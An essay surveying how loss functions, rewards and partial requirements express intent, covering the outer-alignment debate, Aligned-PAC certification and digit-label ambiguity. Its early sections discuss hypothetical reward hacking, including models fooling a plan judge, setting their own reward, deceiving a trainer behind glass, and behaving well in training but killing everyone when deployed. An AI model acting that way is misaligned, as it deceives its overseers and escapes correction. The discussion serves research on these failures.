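A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. The treat makes the dog more likely to lift its paws again, and the trainer can build on that, even though lifted paws are not the goal. Someone who thought that rewards had to encode the goal would withhold the treat until the dog stood up, and might wait a long time.

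Digit recognition has a mild version of the same problem. Developers often soften the labels, so that the correct label gets a target of 0.9 and each of the other ten gets 0.01. The network then scores best by assigning only 90 percent probability to the correct label, even for a perfectly clear 7, which is not what the user wants. Developers soften the labels anyway because it often improves accuracy on new images.

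Turner also argues that a system which did adopt its training objective would have the wrong goal. If you train an AI system to choose plans that get high marks from some judge of how many diamonds each plan will produce, and the training works exactly as intended, the system will care about the marks. It will make diamonds only if it can find no easier way to get high marks. Turner compares this to creating a superintelligent sociopath who cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds. Turner was 95 percent confident that any such judge can be fooled by plans unrelated to what it was supposed to measure, because there are exponentially many plans and a superintelligence would be searching them. Turner says it would be better to build a system that cares about diamonds.

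Turner's evidence that a trained system can pursue something other than its reward comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade acts because he cares about his friends. Past rewards shaped him to care about them, but he is not trying to activate the reward circuits in his brain. When people do pursue the reward itself, it can go badly. Turner recounts the case of a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain, and a button to control it. She found the stimulation erotic, spent whole days pressing the button, lost interest in her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used.

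This shows that a learning system can acquire decent values without wanting its reward. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, which learn differently. Turner estimated its weight at about one bit, only enough to double the odds. It also has little relevance to digit classifiers, because they have no obvious desires.

### Where the two views agree

In Turner's essay, an imaginary defender of outer alignment says that you can reward an AI system for winning at chess without worrying about which chess habits the reward will instil. Turner agrees, because chess is fully observable and a program can check who won. More generally, Turner accepts that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour, and objects only to the idea that the reward must express our values so well that nothing could game it.

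Reading digits is much more like playing chess than like making diamonds. Any careful reader can check the labels, although no program can do so independently. Turner and the proposer could therefore collect the same labelled images, choose the same loss and start the same training run. They would disagree about what to work on for harder tasks. Turner would rather study how a sequence of updates produces a particular kind of thinking than keep improving the score.

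Even if a loss function only shapes a network, its designers still have to know what they want the network to become. Another participant in the 2022 thread made a version of this point to Turner, who had argued that feedback exists to supply updates and does not have to be safe to maximise. In Turner's example, a model penalised each time it is caught lying might learn to be honest in situations where a human would lie, or it might learn something quite alien. The other participant replied that even if reward is only a means of steering what goes on inside a system, designers must use some evidence to decide whether training went well, and that evidence can also mislead them. After the two talked in person, Turner agreed that researchers could not align AI just by watching whether it behaves well and adjusting the process, without some theory for interpreting what they see.

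For a digit reader, the function that maps images to digits is the intended result of training. In Rudner and Toner's terms, Turner's argument is about the design specification and leaves the ideal specification mostly unaffected. Turner's imaginary defender suggests that "outer alignment" could simply mean deciding what values the AI system should have. Turner calls that an important question but asks people to give it a different name.

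### A definition of outer alignment

Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, tried to define outer alignment precisely. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is *intent aligned*. A model is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing the objective revealed by its behaviour would never lead to actions that people would judge bad or dangerous.

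Turner used the tic-tac-toe reward from the start of the thread as a reductio of an earlier wording of this definition. In the real world, some models could earn the maximum reward without really playing tic-tac-toe, by setting the reward to +1 or by repeatedly showing themselves a winning board. Another could play perfectly during training and then kill everyone once deployed. By this definition, nobody has solved alignment for tic-tac-toe, yet training current models on that reward makes them play good tic-tac-toe and do nothing else.

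The digit function rules out more misbehaviour than the tic-tac-toe reward. Hubinger counts everything a model encounters in use as part of the infinite data, so a network that read digits well in training and misread them in the office would not be optimal. One commenter pointed out that a model could still return the correct label for every image while hacking the computer it runs on. Hubinger suggested treating such side effects as part of the model's output. If the loss scores them too, a perfect score leaves little room for misbehaviour. Under the tic-tac-toe reward, an agent that wins every game loses no points for also hurting people.

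A footnote in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* explains that "infinite data" means having the best possible loss on every data point the model ever encounters. One commenter objected that a model only encounters finitely many data points, so it could achieve this by memorising the answers, and asked whether Hubinger meant every data point the model *could* encounter. Hubinger said no, because that would be harder to define and stronger than necessary. He said it is enough for the model to give the optimal answer to every input it actually receives, in training or afterwards. Another commenter thought this missed the point, because a model that has memorised its answers still gets a perfect score, and intuitively it is not intent aligned. If no such model is intent aligned, the commenter argued, then no objective can be outer aligned, because for every objective some memorising model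 gets a perfect score.

Suppose an office will scan ten million images over the lifetime of its digit reader. A table with the right labels for those images, and "7" for everything else, meets Hubinger's standard, and the clerk will never notice an error. Hubinger's reply seems good enough for this clerk. It would be less reassuring from the maker of an automatic lock that would have opened for a burglar, even if no burglar ever tried it. Nobody could compile such a table without knowing in advance which images the office would scan, and a table of the training images alone would fail once new scans arrived.

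The digit function also allows the stronger reading. The set of possible images is finite, so "every input the model could encounter" has an exact meaning, and a model that is right about all of them computes the digit function. Nobody can list the possible inputs of an agent that acts in the world. Hubinger conceded that a reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down in such cases. In a later passage that Turner quotes, Hubinger thought the biggest mistake in the original terminology was its assumption that developers should start from an aligned loss and train a model to pursue it.

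Hubinger also gave Turner a looser definition in private, under which the model should end up with the goal that the reward describes. Turner tested it on an imagined robot that runs through mazes, each with a gold coin at the end. The trainer watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button when the robot reaches the coin. These rewards fit "touch a metal disc" just as well as "get gold coins", and the robot could fool the trainer by putting a convincing display behind the glass. Under the looser definition, neither flaw matters as long as the robot comes to care about gold coins. Turner disagreed with this much less, but pointed out that something other than the rewards must then lead the robot to care about gold coins rather than metal discs. It would have to be the network's *inductive biases*, its tendency to learn some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

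### The function-approximation reply

*"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation* (Davis, 2024) describes neural networks as an elaborate form of curve fitting. This supports Turner on one point and the proposer on another.

The straight line with the smallest total squared error for the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 14) is $y = 3x - 2$. The line with the smallest total absolute error is $y = x$, which passes through every point except the last. The choice of loss determines how the line responds to the data. But $y = 3x - 2$ contains no representation of squared errors, and Davis finds it odd that anyone would want one. Turner would agree that a network that reads digits, similarly, need not represent cross-entropy or have the goal of minimizing it.

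Davis also argues that it makes no sense to ask what a loss function implies without its training data. Cross-entropy, for example, is the same formula whether the network is learning to recognise digits or dog breeds. Once you add the data, the network is approximating a particular function, and you can ask whether it is the right one. Davis imagines a powerful system that learns which actions increase the money in a bank account. If fraud increases the balance, the system will learn to commit fraud because its designers chose the wrong function, even if it generalises exactly as they expected.

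If functions can be right or wrong, the proposer can admit that cross-entropy represents no goal and locate the user's intent in the pairing of images with labels. A commenter on Davis's post added that the type objection is overstated once the data are built into the loss. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss behaves, on the training distribution, exactly as if it preferred low loss, and decision theorists regularly attribute preferences to agents on this basis. The commenter agreed that we can infer little from this about how the network behaves outside that distribution.

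The phrase "function approximation" doesn't explain which functions a network will learn. Another reply to Davis contrasted two problems. The first is to determine whether an odd number of a few fixed positions in a string of bits contain a 1, with a little noise added. A tiny circuit can compute this, but neural networks need exponential size to learn it. The second is to predict the shape of a protein, which networks learned to do after hundreds of scientists had failed for decades. The protein problem isn't simpler by any known measure. So a developer can choose the right function, supply correct examples of it, and still have no theory that predicts whether a network will learn it.

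### Critics of the list, and Turner's revision

Several researchers who commented on Turner's four meanings liked the distinctions but wanted to keep some of the language that Turner would drop. One imagined a programmer who writes a reward function hoping to get a system that tries to do X. This can fail because the reward favours something other than X, or because the system learns the wrong motivation from a reward that correctly favours X. If the reward rarely or never favours the wrong behaviour, the commenter thought it fair to say that it represents the programmer's intention, and expected that changing it would only make things worse. Turner preferred to say "bad action rewarded", which describes what happened without a theory of representation.

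The disagreement is partly about words, but the claim that changing such a reward can only make things worse is substantive. The dog trainer's treats are evidence against it, because rewarding a behaviour that nobody ultimately wants can be the quickest way to teach the one the trainer does want.

A commenter from ARC defended asking whether a badly behaved model would receive a high loss. If it would, gradient descent will tend to correct the behaviour, given enough time. A low loss across a broad range of training environments is also some reason to expect a low loss in others. The commenter also wanted the chisel view tested on existing systems, to see whether it could improve on the predictions people already made. They predicted GPT-3 quite well by asking which next word would best fit its training data, given what it seemed to know. Turner later set a similar test in the essay, promising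 to become more pessimistic about the approach if it had not led to experimentally verified insights within about a year.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) revised some of the predictions but kept the philosophy. Turner still holds that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings, and that no definition makes a trained system pursue its reward. Whether systems do so anyway is an empirical question, and Turner admitted a mistake in the earlier argument about it, which assumed that a system would acquire other goals before it had a concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, though still not the expected result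 of ordinary training.

One reply to the 2025 post suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 have come to want to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what their rewards measured than to what people intended. If that is right, the models' goals partly reflect what their rewards measured, and developers have more reason to care whether a reward matches what they want than Turner's chisel comparison suggests.

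## The view that intent should be stated as many partial requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that people find it much easier to express what they want through a large collection of specific requirements than to encode it in one objective. For example, a clerk who could never write down the ideal digit function can still insist that a coffee stain must not be read as an 8. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs before it will probably do well on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's framework, Aligned-PAC, extends this theory to cover new requirements as well.

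### The driving example

The true objective of a self-driving car is something like "drive safely and comfortably", which nobody knows how to write as a loss. A natural substitute is to imitate human drivers. The network predicts where a human would steer, and its loss is high when it assigned a low probability to what the human did.

One problem is that people drive badly. Many roll through stop signs where the law requires a full stop. Averaging causes a less obvious problem. On a wide road a driver may drift harmlessly left or right, and the network gets a small penalty whenever it predicts the drift imprecisely. Hazards matter far more but are rare, so they barely affect the average.

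Suppose that one scene in 10,000 contains a hazard, and that model A has an average loss of 2.00 on ordinary scenes while model B has 2.01. When there is a hazard, A gives a probability of 0.5 to steering around it and 0.5 to hitting it, while B gives 0.99 to steering around it, so their losses on those scenes are 0.69 and 0.01. Over all scenes, A's better predictions of drifting lower its average loss by about 0.01 relative to B's, and its worse predictions on hazards raise it by only 0.00007. Imitation loss therefore favours A, even though A would hit half the hazards it meets.

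### A requirement, and the chance of failing one

In Aligned-PAC a requirement has three parts: a loss $\ell$, a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, and a pass mark $\tau$. A model $h$ meets the requirement if its average loss on those inputs is no higher than the pass mark:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] \le \tau.$$

The developer also needs a family of requirements, with a probability of drawing each one. If $\mathcal{T}$ is that distribution, the objective is to minimise

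$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau) \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\big],$$

which is the chance that the model fails a randomly drawn requirement.

Suppose the family for the car has two equally likely requirements. One is an imitation loss of at most 2.05 on ordinary roads, and the other is a collision rate of at most 0.02 on a collection of hazards. Both models pass the first, and A's slightly better imitation doesn't improve its score because each requirement is pass or fail. A fails the second and B passes it, so A's score is 0.5 and B's is 0. The rarity of hazards on real roads no longer affects the scores, because the hazard requirement has its own inputs.

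So a model cannot make up for hitting obstacles by predicting routine steering more precisely, but it can still make up for failing one requirement by passing others. In a family of 20 equally likely requirements, a car that failed only the hazard requirement would score 0.05, while a car that avoided hazards but failed two comfort requirements would score a worse 0.10. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that whoever sets the probabilities decides how much hazards count. They also analyse a version that squares the amount by which a model misses each pass mark, so that serious failures count more than narrow ones.

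### Requirements for a digit reader

The clerk with the paper forms might start with these five:

| Requirement | Inputs | Loss on each input | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read clear digits | Clear digits from the office's forms | 1 for any wrong answer | 0.01 |
| Reject non-digits | Blank boxes, stains, letters | 1 if the answer is a digit | 0.01 |
| Keep 1 and 7 apart | Clear 1s and 7s in many hands | 1 for a wrong digit, 0.1 for X | 0.005 |
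| Ignore small shifts | Pairs of scans, one moved by two pixels | 1 if the two answers differ | 0.02 |
| Cope with a new scanner | Clear digits from other scanners | 1 for any wrong answer | 0.02 |

The third requirement records that the clerk would much rather check a form by hand than pay £700 instead of £100, a preference that cross-entropy did not reflect.

The inputs come from different places. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, by Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, describes a pedestrian detector whose developers could collect new photographs of people in wheelchairs, alter sunny photographs to look rainy, and sort existing ones by the pedestrian's age. Similarly, the clerk would have to collect stained examples, but could shift existing scans by computer and pick out the 1s and 7s from a set already labelled. Yang and colleagues score each such "capability" by the model's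 failure rate, because learned models are expected to make occasional mistakes.

People can apply the fourth requirement without knowing the right label. The best argument for partial requirements is that people can be certain of one without knowing the full function. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, give a medical example. Nobody knows a patient's true risk of developing diabetes within ten years, but it cannot be lower than the risk within five. They trained several kinds of model on British health records to predict the risk at each horizon from one to ten years. The neural networks' predictions broke this rule at least once for over 99 percent of patients. Predictions from random forests, which average many decision trees, broke it for only about 20 percent. Yet random forests were the least accurate models on the usual measure, so accuracy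 alone would not have revealed the problem.

One set of 243 logical rules for labelling road scenes includes the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At least 89 percent of the predictions from six video models broke one or more of the rules, and even the human-made training labels broke some.

The other four requirements for digits still depend on the ideal function, since a "wrong answer" is one that careful readers would reject. For digits, the third view largely divides the first view into separate requirements and weights them by importance. Its advantage is clearer for driving, where people can state many of the requirements but not a complete specification.

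### How much testing is enough

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a way for a developer to judge how a trained model would do on the whole family of requirements without testing every one. The developer draws $n$ requirements at random, tests the model on $k$ fresh examples for each, and accepts it only if its average loss meets the pass mark on every requirement drawn.

The developer first chooses three numbers. The violation rate $\epsilon$ is the share of the family that the model may fail badly. The margin $\gamma$ defines "badly": the true average loss exceeds the pass mark by more than $\gamma$. The error probability $\delta$ limits the chance that a model above the violation rate gets through. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, it is enough to take

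$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil, \qquad n = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With all three numbers at 0.05, the first formula gives 0.693 / 0.005 = 138.6, so 139 examples for each requirement. The second gives 2 × 2.996 / 0.05 = 119.8, so 120 requirements. The whole test takes 120 × 139 = 16,680 examples.

If a model badly fails more than 5 percent of the requirements in the family, each draw has at least a 0.05 chance of picking one that it fails badly. By Hoeffding's inequality, 139 examples expose that failure at least half the time. Each draw therefore exposes a failure with probability at least 0.025, and the chance that the model passes all 120 draws is at most $0.975^{120}$, or about 0.048. This few examples are enough for each requirement because the developer never has to judge every requirement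 correctly.

If requirements are harder to obtain than examples, the same theorem allows fewer requirements with more examples for each. With 600 examples each, 64 requirements are enough, for a total of 38,400 examples. A margin of 0.05 is loose for a digit reader whose pass mark is 0.01, since only an error rate above 6 percent counts as a bad failure. Tightening the margin to 0.01 raises the number of examples to 3,466 for each of the 120 requirements, or 415,920 in all.

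### What passing certifies

The 5 percent is the chance that a bad model passes, not the chance that a passing model is bad. If a company submits 1,000 models that all exceed the violation rate, up to about 50 will pass, all of them bad.

The developer must also finalize the model before drawing the test requirements. Someone who submits 20 bad models, even with fresh requirements for each, could have up to a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer repairs a model after seeing which requirements it failed and then tests it on the same ones.

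Good models can fail too. Suppose every pass mark is 0.02 and a digit reader's true error rate is 0.01 on each requirement, half the rate allowed. On 139 examples, it will make three or more mistakes, and so miss the pass mark, about 16 percent of the time. Its chance of passing all 120 tests is less than one in a billion. With pass marks of 0.05, that chance would be about 94 percent. The procedure therefore suits developers who can set pass marks well above a good model's error rates.

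A more serious limit is that the result applies only to the chosen family of requirements. Suppose the developer automatically generates one requirement for each combination of 90 possible digit mix-ups, five pens and four scanners. That makes 1,800 requirements, of which 20 concern reading a 1 as a 7. A reader that misread every 1 as a 7 would fail only those 20, about 1 percent of the family and well within the permitted 5 percent. The 120 draws would have a 26 percent chance of missing all 20. The reader could also call every coffee stain an 8 and still pass, because no requirement covers stains.

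Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that a large collection of near-duplicate requirements may leave important aspects of a task unspecified, and they list constructing a faithful family as an open problem. The certificate thus moves the difficulty of stating intent from writing a single loss to choosing a list of requirements and their weights. This is progress if people notice a missing requirement more easily than a flaw in a formula. That seems likely for systems that read digits, but it is harder to judge for systems that do many things.

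### From the training requirements to unseen ones

To train a model on these requirements, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose repeatedly reweighting them. The developer starts with equal weights, trains a model on the weighted average loss, and tests it on fresh examples from each requirement. The developer then multiplies the weight of requirement $i$ by $e^{\eta v_i}$, where $v_i$ is the measured loss minus the pass mark and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. For example, suppose two requirements have equal weights and $\eta = 1$. If the model's loss is 0.3 above the pass mark on one and 0.1 below it on the other, the failed requirement gets about 60 percent of the weight in the next round.

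After enough rounds, a system that picks one of the resulting models at random each time will, with high probability, meet every training requirement on average. The proof assumes that a single model could meet all the requirements with some margin, and that training always finds a nearly optimal model for any weights. Because the guarantee holds only on average, a car that picks one of ten models for each trip could sometimes pick one that handles hazards badly.

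This theorem covers only the requirements used in training. The paper leaves open how many of those a system must learn before it will also meet unseen ones, although the name "alignment via generalization" implies that it will. The paper notes that elementary bounds exist for a finite set of possible models, but these bounds are impractical for neural networks. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the usual calculation gives a minimum of more than two billion training requirements for an accuracy of 0.05.

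A little evidence suggests that partial tests predict behaviour on other kinds of input. Yang, Brower-Sinning and their co-authors trained 100 copies of a language model to tell positive from negative reviews of home and kitchen products. The copies were about equally accurate on these reviews, but their accuracy differed on reviews of ten other kinds of product. Results on eight narrow tests, such as handling "not" or "however", significantly improved predictions of accuracy for five of the ten. Tests on random subsets of reviews did not help in the same way. This is encouraging, but the study covers only new inputs for one task, and predicting whether a model meets a different requirement could be much harder.

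### The software engineers' version

Software engineers had reached a similar position. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, contrast a program that computes taxes with a system that writes captions for photographs. A tax return is either correct or wrong, and nobody would accept a program that got only 98 percent of returns right. Captions have no such standard, and developers use machine learning "exactly because we do not have a specification in the first place". Accuracy then measures how well a model fits its purpose, and a single wrong answer is not a bug in the usual sense.

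They add that ordinary software rarely has a complete specification either. Most specifications are informal, cover only part of the behaviour, or are unwritten, and engineers work with them anyway. They end by urging developers to explore what specifications they can give for learned models, "however partial".

But the same essay explains why a set of partial specifications can mislead. It describes two plug-ins for a blog, one that replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another that turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works alone, but together they can mangle the page because the weather code ends in the characters that the second plug-in looks for. In a captioning system made of three learned parts, correcting the object detector's mistakes on a picture of a teddy bear made the final caption worse, because a later part then added a person who was not there.

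Aligned-PAC avoids part of this problem by testing the whole system. Still, each requirement covers its own set of inputs, and a faint, slightly shifted 7 on a stained form from a new scanner may fall outside all of these sets. Twenty such conditions, each present or absent, give over a million combinations. Requirements can also conflict. If 3 percent of forms are unreadable, no reader can return X for all of them and also return X on at most 1 percent of forms. The training theorem assumes that no such conflicts exist.

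Telling a system its requirements is different from testing whether it meets them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements for three tasks given to language models, such as that a travel adviser should mention visas. In 41.1 percent of cases where a prompt omitted a requirement, the models still met it at least 98 percent of the time. But updates could change how well a model met unstated requirements. One 2024 update made GPT-4o 48 percent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Putting more requirements in the prompt did not solve the problem, since the models followed each one less reliably as the list grew. Newer models probably cope with longer lists, but any update still produces a different model, so a certificate for the earlier model no longer applies.

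### Stating intent for AI-written code

A programmer's request to an AI can have more than one meaning. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while another may want to drop every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. A formal specification would settle which result the program should produce, but only the user can tell whether the specification is right.

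Partial specifications help because a user can judge one concrete case at a time. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is correct. In a small study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40 to 84 percent. TiCoder looks for the most informative questions instead of drawing them at random, a strategy the Aligned-PAC guarantees do not cover. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that requirement generators that adapt to the model need a separate analysis.

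Complete specifications are harder to get right, even for small programs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing formal specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. One of its simpler examples is finding the *first* position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that omits "first" is too weak and accepts wrong answers, while one that forbids repeated numbers is too strong and rejects valid lists. The best of six models succeeded on 77.8 percent of the problems, and agents often failed to specify problems that they could write correct code for. Measured success fell as the researchers added tests, so a small set of tests makes specifications look better than they are.

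People make such mistakes too. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, an AI system's specifications matched the written problem in 97.4 percent of cases, while 8.5 percent of the human-written reference specifications were inconsistent with it. The two benchmarks are too different to compare directly, but the result is a reason not to treat human specifications as ground truth.

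A proof does not reveal these errors, because it compares the program only with the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used 182 formally verified programs whose specifications disagreed with their descriptions. To detect such disagreements, one AI model translates the specification back into English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. This did 8 to 10 percentage points better than showing a single model the request and the specification together. In a variant of the method, however, the advantage over a better-informed single model nearly vanished with the strongest judge.

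Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that AI systems might also write the requirements for Aligned-PAC, but warn that the AI that writes them and the learner could share blind spots. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. The researchers gave three models a written requirement and an incorrect program, without revealing that it was incorrect, and asked for a specification. They could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 incorrect programs, although their checks could not classify many of the more complex ones. Between 4 and 9 percent of the programs passed verification despite their bugs. In more than half of these cases, the specification had copied the bug rather than being too vague to catch it. A requirement writer should therefore probably not see the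 behaviour that the requirement is meant to test.

### Whether a complete specification of harm is impossible

If complete specifications were impossible in principle, partial ones would be the only option. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove using information theory that harm cannot be completely specified.

Let $O$ be the true classification of a case as harmful or not, and $I$ the information in a system's specification. The entropy $H(O)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the classification is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information $I(O;I)$ is the amount by which the specification reduces that uncertainty. Young's theorem is that

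$$I(O;I) < H(O),$$

so some uncertainty always remains. The proof has two steps. Harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would lack nothing, which is a contradiction.

The first step carries the whole conclusion. By definition,

$$I(O;I) = H(O) - H(O \mid I),$$

where $H(O \mid I)$ is the uncertainty left once the specification is known. To say that harm contains information missing from the specification is to say that $H(O \mid I)$ is greater than zero, and that is just the theorem in other words. What needs proof is that being *external* to a specification implies that something is missing from it.

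A list can settle which cases have a property even when the property doesn't depend on the list. For example, the list 2, 3, 5, 7 settles which whole numbers from 1 to 10 are prime. A specification of harm only has to give the right verdict on each case, so it can succeed even if specifications are like maps, as Young suggests, and cannot contain everything about their territory.

Young also argues from ambiguity. A hospital that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries may find that "minimise harm" has no single meaning. This difficulty is a better reason for pessimism than the theorem, but it doesn't show that a specification must lose information. Young infers that no system can capture all of the true classification because it has some entropy. But a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a written record of the result captures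 the whole bit. If people mean different things by harm, someone could in principle specify each meaning exactly, and the dispute would be over which one to use.

Young suggests measuring the gap. For instance, human labels for 1,000 triage cases might have an entropy of 0.8 bits, of which a system captures 0.4. That result would show that this system falls short, but not that every system must. Young concedes that the proof relies on assumptions about external reference that others could challenge. Even if those assumptions held, the theorem would set no minimum size for the gap, so a specification could capture 99.99 percent of the information about harm without contradicting the theorem.

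## Does every image have a correct label?

Suppose someone writes a 7 with such a short top stroke that every reader takes it for a 1. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) mentions a similar case, in which most other people may see a 1 where the writer intended a 7. "The digit the writer meant" and "the digit readers see" are therefore different functions that give this image different labels. The label X doesn't help, because no reader finds the mark doubtful.

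Which function the user wants depends on the purpose. A bank reading cheques wants the amount the customer meant to pay. A teacher grading handwriting wants to know what other people will see, so a pupil who meant a 7 and produced a 1 should lose a mark. The function in the 2022 thread, which labels an image with a digit if the image plainly shows that digit, suits the teacher. The clerk with the paper forms, like the bank, wants what the writers meant, and can use the readers' function only because it nearly always gives the same answer.

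An image alone doesn't determine which digit the writer meant. Two people can produce the same 9,216 pixel values, one meaning a 1 and the other a 7, and no single label is right for both. The best single label is the digit that people who make that mark usually mean, which depends on who they are. If 95 percent of the people who make it in one office mean a 1, while in another office 40 percent mean a 1 and 60 percent mean a 7, the best label is 1 in the first office and 7 in the second. So a user who wants the writer's digit has to specify a population of writers as well as a set of images.

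### The line between a digit and an X

With the label X, the ideal function doesn't have to assign a digit to an ambiguous image, but somebody still has to decide which images are ambiguous. A mark that could equally be a 4 or a 9 is clearly ambiguous, while one that is 99 percent likely to be a 4 probably isn't, at least for most purposes.

The standard way to draw the line is a rule that Chow published in 1970. Suppose a misreading costs 1, a rejection costs $c$, and the best label has probability $p$ of being right. Answering then costs $1-p$ on average, so it is better to reject when

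$$1 - p > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - c.$$

If a rejection has a loss of 0.1, the rule is to reject whenever the best label is less than 90 percent likely. Answering has an average loss of 0.2 at $p = 0.8$, twice that of rejecting, but only 0.05 at $p = 0.95$. At exactly 0.9 the two losses are equal, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that either choice is optimal.

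The user has to supply $c$ because the image doesn't determine it. An archivist who finds a blank half as bad as a mistake has $c = 0.5$ and wants an answer whenever the best label is at least 50 percent likely. If a mark is 70 percent likely to be a 4, the archivist wants the label 4, but the clerk, with $c = 0.1$, wants X.

The cost of a misreading can vary across a form, even for one user. Suppose a mark is 95 percent likely to be a 1. In the pence column, where a misreading costs 1, accepting the mark as a 1 costs 0.05 on average, so the clerk should accept it. In the hundreds column, where a misreading might cost 10, accepting it costs 0.5 on average, so the clerk should check the form. The scan of a single digit doesn't show which column it came from, so no function of the image alone gives the clerk the right label in both columns. For similar reasons, *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit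 Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) uses task-specific measures to score the reading of whole numbers.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that people usually don't know their costs, and that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has. An ideal function may assume exact probabilities, but its author still has to say what they are probabilities of. All readers would call the 7 that looks like a 1 a 1, so a function based on what readers would say has $p = 1$ and returns 1. If a fifth of the people who make such marks mean a 7, a function based on what writers meant has $p = 0.8$, and a clerk with $c = 0.1$ wants X. The user has to choose between these functions before applying Chow's rule.

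People often set a threshold without stating any costs. *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model* (2021) describes a project that transcribed 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes and sent those with a confidence below 0.65, an estimated 68,000 images (2.93 percent), to a person. If those confidences were accurate probabilities, the threshold would imply that a manual check cost about a third as much as an error.

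The choice of outputs is also up to the user. X covers blank boxes, coffee stains and marks that could be either a 4 or a 9, though a clerk might handle these differently. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) proposes returning every plausible digit, and finds that in postal codes 4 is easily confused with 9, and 3, 5 and 8 with one another. A clerk who received "4 or 9" might use the total at the bottom of the form to decide between them. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) includes a synthetic image in which a 0 and a 7 are both clearly visible. The 2022 definition fits this image badly unless "ambiguous" also covers images with two clear digits.

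### How much readers disagree

Most older studies of human digit reading forced people to answer. In *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, Chaaban and Scheessele (2007) showed four students 2,007 digits from a postal collection and asked for a digit even when the image was ambiguous. The students were wrong 2.37 percent of the time, excluding four images whose labels looked mistaken. Two earlier studies of the same images had found error rates of 2.5 and 1.51 percent. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) estimates the human error rate on MNIST at only about 0.2 percent, but notes that nobody had measured it on the whole test set.

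An "error" in these studies is a disagreement with the dataset's label, so the figures depend on the labels being right. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) reports that a program misread 0.5 percent of another set of handwritten digits, while its authors misread more than 1.5 percent even after practising for a few days. A program can easily be better than one person at predicting what most people would say. But no program could read more accurately than people do collectively if their collective verdict made a label correct, whereas one could if the labels came from the writers, as they did in MNIST, whose labels Pavlovic and colleagues trace to the writing process.

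Pavlovic and colleagues asked 480 people to judge about 70 images each, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Ten "no" answers counted as "not a digit". About six people saw each image. For roughly 3,000 images from MNIST, they were unanimous on 60 percent, and their most popular label differed from the original on about 3 percent, in some cases perhaps because the original was a plain mistake. Pavlovic and colleagues had deliberately included many images that were hard for a small network, so disagreement is presumably much rarer in MNIST as a whole.

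They also used about 2,500 images from Ambiguous-MNIST, a collection introduced in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). One neural network made the images by blending two digits, and another labelled them. Readers were unanimous on only 19 percent of the images, and their most common label differed from the network's on about a third. So a network's probabilities are a poor substitute for readers' judgements on ambiguous images, where the user most needs those judgements.

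Much of the disagreement over labels seems to come from differences in how people see images, rather than from careless clicking, which would still leave a careful reader with a definite answer. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), Wei, Zhang and colleagues generated 19,943 digit images near the boundaries where classifiers switch from one digit to another. They asked 246 people to label images with a digit from 0 to 9 and collected 116,715 answers. People disagreed on more than half of the images. The researchers then tuned one network to the whole group's answers and a separate copy to each person's. The personal copy predicted that person's answers better for 241 of the 246 people, by about five percentage points on average, which suggests that some people fairly consistently see a 3 where others see a 5.

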